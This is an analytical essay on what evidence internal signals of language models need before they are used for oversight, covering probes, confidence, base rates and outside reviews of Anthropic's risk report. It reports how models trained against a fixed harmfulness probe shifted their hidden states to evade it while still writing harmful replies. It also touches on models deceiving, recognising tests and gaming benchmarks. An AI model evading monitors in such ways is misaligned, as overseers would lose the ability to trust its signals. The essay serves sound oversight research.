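A signal has *no information* about correctness if its values are distributed the same way on right and wrong answers. It has information that *only a trained reader can extract* if simple summaries of it fail to predict correctness but a classifier trained on labelled answers succeeds. A signal's information *does not transfer* if its relation to correctness weakens or reverses on new data. A signal has *no added value* if simpler signals already identify the same errors.

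| Case | Kind of failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of averaged attention maps | No information | Results for counting and spatial questions might differ |
| Complete attention maps | Only a trained reader can extract it | The result comes from one model and one benchmark |
| Heatmap position, positive findings | No information within most findings; does not transfer in pooled data | Estimates for single findings are imprecise |
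| Heatmap position, missed findings | Does not transfer | The mix of findings may account for the local gains |
| Norm of the hidden state | Probably no information | Direct tests are scarce |
| Stated confidence in small models | Little information | Another way of asking may work better |
| Total fall in uncertainty | Does not transfer; perhaps no added value | It might still help in combination with final entropy |
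| Repeated agreement | No information about errors the model repeats | The share of such errors depends on the model and task |
| Output confidence | Does not transfer | The yes-or-no format may explain its weakest results |
| Probes | Only a trained reader can extract it; often does not transfer; sometimes little added value | More varied training data may improve transfer |

The row a case belongs in depends on how much of a quantity someone reads, so LLaVA's attention maps appear in two rows, one for their sharpness and one for the complete maps. Similarly, the stated confidence of Cacioli's small model was close to useless, while probes on its hidden states had AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837 on the same questions.

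The heatmaps are the hardest case to classify. The reversal between Maryland and Hanoi looks like a failure to transfer, but it nearly disappeared within individual findings, which suggests that there was hardly any information to transfer. An overseer knows which finding a flag concerns, so the analysis within individual findings is more useful to them.

Agreement between repeated samples only partly fits the scheme, because it is good at detecting errors that vary between samples. When all ten samples agreed in the study by Mann and colleagues, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. In the other 9% of these cases, all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, so checking for agreement could not detect the error.

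Stated confidence in newer models may not belong in the table. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark on which the small models had done badly. All eight models were still overconfident on a related benchmark with images, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 59.6 points for others, but rescaling can correct this overconfidence.

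Some evidence contradicts the label "no information" for activation strength. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified attention heads that represent the task a prompt sets, and found that their outputs had a larger average norm on prompts the model answered correctly. This supports the intuition that a strong response is a good sign, at least for heads already linked to the task. It doesn't show that the norm of a whole hidden state predicts correctness, because the hidden state combines these heads' outputs with everything else the model has computed.

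## What evidence to require before a signal is used for oversight

How much evidence a signal needs depends on how people use it. A researcher who follows up a misleading signal loses some time, but a company that uses it to approve an AI agent's actions automatically may never notice the mistakes, because nobody reviews the approved actions.

The requirements below are listed in the order they are best checked. The early ones take the least work, and a signal that fails one of them is rarely worth testing against the later ones.

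1. State the claim precisely: which signal, how to compute it, which errors it should predict, and for which model and tasks. Otherwise a researcher can try 28 layers and report the best one as if it had been the plan.
2. Collect correctness labels for individual answers, from a source that doesn't use the signal. Shared information flatters the signal, as when Cochran took both the final entropy and the label from the same five continuations.
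3. Measure what the signal adds to output confidence and to a baseline that uses only the text. A signal that duplicates cheaper ones catches no further errors, which was the trouble with the chest X-ray heatmaps.
4. Report results within each task. A pooled AUROC can come entirely from telling hard tasks from easy ones, like that of the probe Bulut reconstructed.
5. Freeze the formula and the threshold, then test both on data from another place or task. An overseer often has to start using a signal before new labels exist, and in Hanoi a frozen weight on the heatmaps pointed the wrong way.
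6. Have another team reproduce the result. People tend to overlook their own errors and lucky samples, and it took Cochran's reproduction to show that a signal Zhao had dismissed works on competition problems.
7. Test whether people or systems decide better with the signal than without it. They may ignore a good signal, misread it or trust it too much, as some doctors did when heatmaps accompanied normal images.

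### How much each use needs

| Evidence | Finding a research lead | Choosing cases to review | Approving actions automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | A rough version will do | Needed | Needed |
| Independent labels | A small set | Needed | Needed, with many approved cases |
| Added value | Can wait | Needed | Needed |
| Results within each task | Can wait | Needed if reviewers compare cases from one task | Needed |
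| External validation | Can wait | The ranking has to hold | The ranking and the threshold have to hold |
| Independent reproduction | Can wait | Worth having | Needed |
| Test of decisions | Can wait | A trial with the reviewers | Needed, with the whole system |

The network that Mann and colleagues trained on LLaVA's complete attention maps is a good research lead, but a result from one model and one benchmark justifies only further experiments on other models.

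A signal used to choose cases for review can be less reliable than one used to approve cases automatically, because the alternative is often to pick cases at random. If the threshold is wrong, reviewers can start with the most suspicious cases and stop when they run out of time. Their verdicts also supply new labels, but only for the cases they review. Overseers can't find out what the signal misses unless they also check a random sample of the other cases.

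### Labels and text-only baselines

Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can change how impressive its result looks. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-14B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then trained probes on the model's hidden states, recorded while it reread its analysis. The probes had to detect whether the analysis identified a flaw, traced how data moved through the code, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their average AUROCs were between 0.84 and 0.98.

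Simple classifiers based only on which words occurred in the same passages did about as well as the probes, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The probes also had no greater advantage on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by another model. They may have detected only information in the text, which anyone can read without access to hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists missing baselines among the field's main evaluation problems, along with cherry-picked examples and results that are hard to reproduce.

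The security study also shows why good labels are hard to get. Two people with the same information judged the model's analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Better models will make this harder. As Li and colleagues point out, once a monitor may be more capable than the people who check it, agreement with their labels can no longer be used to certify it. The labels then have to come from another source, such as running the attack the model describes to see whether it works.

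### Testing decisions

To test whether explanations help people, Barez and colleagues propose a simple difference:

$$U = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

The predictions concern the model's behaviour on new inputs. For oversight, the natural version replaces them with decisions to accept or reject an answer.

A signal can raise the share of reviewers' decisions that are correct and still cause the harm that matters most, which is that they accept more wrong answers. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are right. Without a signal, reviewers accept 90% of the right answers and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so 87% of their decisions are correct. With a persuasive signal, they accept 98% of the right answers but reject only 20% of the wrong ones. About 90% of their decisions are now correct, but the wrong answers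 they accept have doubled from 4% to 8% of all answers. A trial should therefore report decisions on right and wrong answers separately, and it should include enough wrong answers to measure how often reviewers reject them.

### When errors are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If 200 of 10,000 answers (2%) are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers will find 160 errors and raise 980 false alarms. Only 160 of its 1,140 flags, or 14%, are right.

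In general, if $p$ is the share of wrong answers, $s$ the share of errors that the detector catches and $f$ the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

The table applies the same detector to 10,000 answers at three error rates.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors found | False alarms | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
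|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

If this detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC is about 0.93, higher than that of most signals tested on new data. For half of its flags to be right when the model gets 2% of answers wrong, the detector would have to flag only 1.6% of the correct answers while still catching 80% of the errors.

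A detector whose flags are right 14% of the time may be acceptable for choosing which answers to review. Checking 1,140 answers at random would find about 23 errors, while checking the 1,140 that the detector flags would find 160. But reviewers who see six false alarms for every real error may start to approve flagged answers without checking them carefully, and only a trial with reviewers can show whether this happens.

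For automatic approval, the last column matters more. The detector would let through 40 errors among 8,860 approved answers, which may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations but not for bank transfers. Measuring how many errors get through also takes many labels. Even if every answer in a random sample of approved answers is right, the sample must contain about 3,000 answers to give 95% confidence that the error rate among approved answers is below 0.1%. The share of errors that the detector catches is just as hard to estimate precisely. A test set of 1,000 answers with a 2% error rate contains about 20 errors, and catching 16 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

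### What interventions add

An intervention can show why a signal works, which helps researchers judge whether it will keep working. Barez and colleagues distinguish three tests of a component, such as a group of attention heads. The *necessity* score is the share of performance that disappears when researchers disable the component. The *sufficiency* score is the share that remains when they disable everything else. *Specificity* compares the effect on the target task with the effects on other tasks.

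Suppose a model answers 80% of arithmetic questions correctly, 20% with the component disabled, and 60% with only the component active. Necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 60/80 = 0.75. If disabling the component also lowers spelling accuracy by 30 points and geography accuracy by 10, specificity is the 60-point drop in arithmetic divided by the total drop, or 60/(60 + 30 + 10) = 0.6. The survey recommends comparing necessity and sufficiency with those of random components of the same size, because removing almost any large component lowers accuracy somewhat.

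These scores describe the component's effect on average performance, so they can't replace a prediction test. A component that is equally active on every question could have a necessity of 1 and an AUROC of 0.5.

In the security study, Li and colleagues removed the variation in the hidden states along the direction of the flaw-identification probe. The model's verdict on the code changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. This is some evidence that the direction affects the answer, but it isn't strong, because only 36 of the 59 pairs of verdicts were readable. The result also doesn't show whether the verdicts were right. The probe's labels recorded whether an analysis identified a flaw, not whether the flaw existed.

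Judging whether an analysis was correct proved difficult even for a jury of three OpenAI models that had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury chose the right label out of three for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make the program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

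On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, a mixed jury of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was right 71% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. That comparison was exploratory, and the Google model supplied usable votes in only 15 of the 59 cases.

Interventions are most useful after a signal has passed a prediction test, because an overseer can't act on knowledge of a signal's mechanism if the signal doesn't predict errors. If reordering the answer options changes the signal but not the model's accuracy, the signal probably depends on the format.

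### Factual errors, deception and intent

Nearly all the evidence on internal signals so far concerns factual errors or mistakes in reading images and solving problems. Deception needs a different label, because it depends on how an answer relates to what the model otherwise treats as true.

| The model's answer without pressure | Its answer under pressure | Factually right? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
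| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

A detector trained on factual labels learns to separate the first and last rows from the two in the middle. To detect dishonesty, it would have to separate the first two rows from the last two. These tasks only partly overlap, and a detector could do well on factual labels with few or no examples of the third row.

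Uncertainty signals may also do worse on deception, because a model that has the right answer could still give a different one consistently and with high probability, like the repeated errors that self-consistency misses. Checking whether this happens requires a separate test with labels for deception.

Even a good label for dishonesty doesn't establish intent. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) measured honesty by whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts its stated belief. In one example, a user asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, and the open model Qwen3-14B wrote one. The article is false, and the model would presumably have said so if asked plainly, but it was complying with a request rather than pursuing a plan to mislead. A claim about intent needs evidence that distinguishes the two, such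 as cases in which nobody asked for a falsehood and the model stood to gain from one. Such cases may be rare. At a base rate of 0.1% (the bottom row of the base-rate table), a detector as good as the one in the table's example raises about 126 flags for each real case it finds.

### The Evidential Chain Standard

Li and colleagues propose the Evidential Chain Standard, a way of reporting claims about written reasoning that makes such gaps visible. The chain links the model's internal computation to its written reasoning, the written reasoning to the final answer, and the reasoning and answer together to a monitor's verdict. Each claim comes with a short *licensing statement* that specifies the property claimed, the material the researchers examined, and the links the claim needs. Each link is supported, unsupported (tested, but the connection was not established), or merely assumed.

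A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, and not licensed if any of those links is unsupported. If no link is unsupported but at least one is assumed, the conclusion is conditionally licensed and should be stated with a way to test the assumption.

The paper applies the standard to its own experiment on deference to authority. DeepSeek-14B answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong option. With the sentence, the model chose that option 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, then had to identify the swayed answers, and it classified all 22 cases correctly, 11 swayed and 11 not (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 100%). The researchers also tried seven ways to find a compact part of DeepSeek-14B responsible for the effect,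 but none succeeded.

They imagine a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant based on this model. The licensing statement comes out as follows.

| Link | Evidence | Status | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to written reasoning | 73% of the selected reasoning texts mention the professor, but no test connected this to the computation | Unsupported | Showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer: not licensed |
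| Written reasoning to final answer | None | Assumed | Treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning: conditionally licensed |
| Reasoning and answer to monitor | 22 of 22 cases | Supported | Using the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar cases: licensed |

The statement prevents readers from wrongly inferring from the monitor's perfect score that the written reasoning is a true account. But the use permitted in the last row is less valuable than it seems. The monitor had the answer key, which an overseer would lack on new questions. The model had given the professor's option in every swayed case and the right one in every other case, so a rule that looked only at the final answer also scored 22 out of 22, and the reasoning added no measurable benefit. Li and colleagues report all of this, but the link still counts as supported because the statement's comparison is with a 50%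 baseline.

The standard is therefore only as demanding as the baseline its user chooses. It calls for researchers to name the baseline, so readers can object to it, but it sets no minimum. A licence also doesn't require another team to reproduce the result or test the monitor elsewhere. The standard is a good format for the first of the seven requirements, but the evidence that goes into it has to come from the other six.

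### Would strict standards discard useful signals?

A critic could object that imperfect signals are still useful, and that an overseer who waits for complete evidence will go without help in the meantime. Li and colleagues respond to a version of this objection about written reasoning. They don't consider it useless, but they want claims about it to specify the monitor, the test, the baseline and the way it fails.

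Even a weak signal can help a reviewer find more errors. Suppose a signal has an AUROC of 0.60, its scores follow normal distributions, and 2% of 10,000 answers are wrong. A reviewer with time for 1,000 answers would find about 20 errors by picking at random and about 35 by picking the answers with the most suspicious scores. That gain is worthwhile for a signal that takes almost no compute. But automatically approving the other 9,000 answers would be a bad idea, because about 165 of them would be wrong, an error rate of 1.8% compared with 2% for the whole set.

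Combining weak signals can also produce a stronger one. Ten signals with an AUROC of 0.60 each could be combined into one with an AUROC of about 0.79 if they are independent of one another among right answers and among wrong ones. Ten copies of the same signal would still have an AUROC of 0.60. Real signals fall between these two cases, and several that people hoped would add information to output confidence turned out to nearly duplicate it.

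The objection is a good argument against setting a single high threshold for every use. Testing added value is still necessary because it shows which weak signals are worth keeping. A signal with an AUROC of 0.60 that catches errors nothing else catches is more useful to an overseer than one with an AUROC of 0.80 that adds nothing to the output probability.

### Testing again after training

Evidence about a signal can stop being valid if a model is trained on that signal, because the model may learn to produce good values without the behaviour they used to indicate. Cochran's warning about training models to produce falling entropy therefore applies to any signal.

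*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* demonstrates this with probes for harmful text. The researchers first trained a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, so that a hidden state $h$ with a score $z(h)$ above zero counted as harmful. Then they trained open models that readily comply with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. For each word of a reply, the model incurred the penalty

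$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h)\big),$$

and a second penalty kept its behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. The probe penalty is zero as soon as the score falls to −1. The formula doesn't specify how the score has to fall, and changing the hidden states while still writing harmful replies is one way.

With a fixed probe, this is what happened. The hidden states crossed to the harmless side and the replies stayed harmful, so an overseer who relied on the old probe would have seen a great improvement that had not occurred. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, the replies did become much less harmful. (They changed in an unexpected way. The model seldom refused, and a request for bomb-making instructions produced a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish.)

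When the researchers trained new probes on the finished models, the AUROCs were comparable to those on the original models. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that developers should never train on such signals. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two properties, harmfulness and dishonesty, in a few models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It also shows that the hidden states can retain the information even when the existing detector stops working.

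Training a model on any signal makes earlier tests of that signal out of date, so the signal has to be tested again with labelled answers from the newly trained model. The same applies to milder forms of pressure, such as when a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms. This selects for a low signal even if the signal was never used in training.

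### Outsiders judging the evidence

A company that builds a model, designs the signals and decides whether they are good enough has an interest in the result. One remedy is to let outsiders judge the evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out such evidence as a series of numbered claims. The section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. In support, it cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the training process and an assessment of the models' behaviour. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

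In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic omitted from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

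The review thus separates its conclusion from the evidence offered for it. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it stays low only while those limits last, and this gives no reason to trust the monitoring of a more capable model. The central claim is also very hard to test the way one would test an error detector, because misalignment that nobody has noticed leaves no labelled cases for calculating what share an assessment catches. Researchers can build models with known faults and check whether the assessment finds them, but these faults may differ from those that arise by accident.

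A whole safety assessment can fail in the same way as the fixed probe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark.

Outside review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

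METR had much wider access for a later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence that persuaded it.
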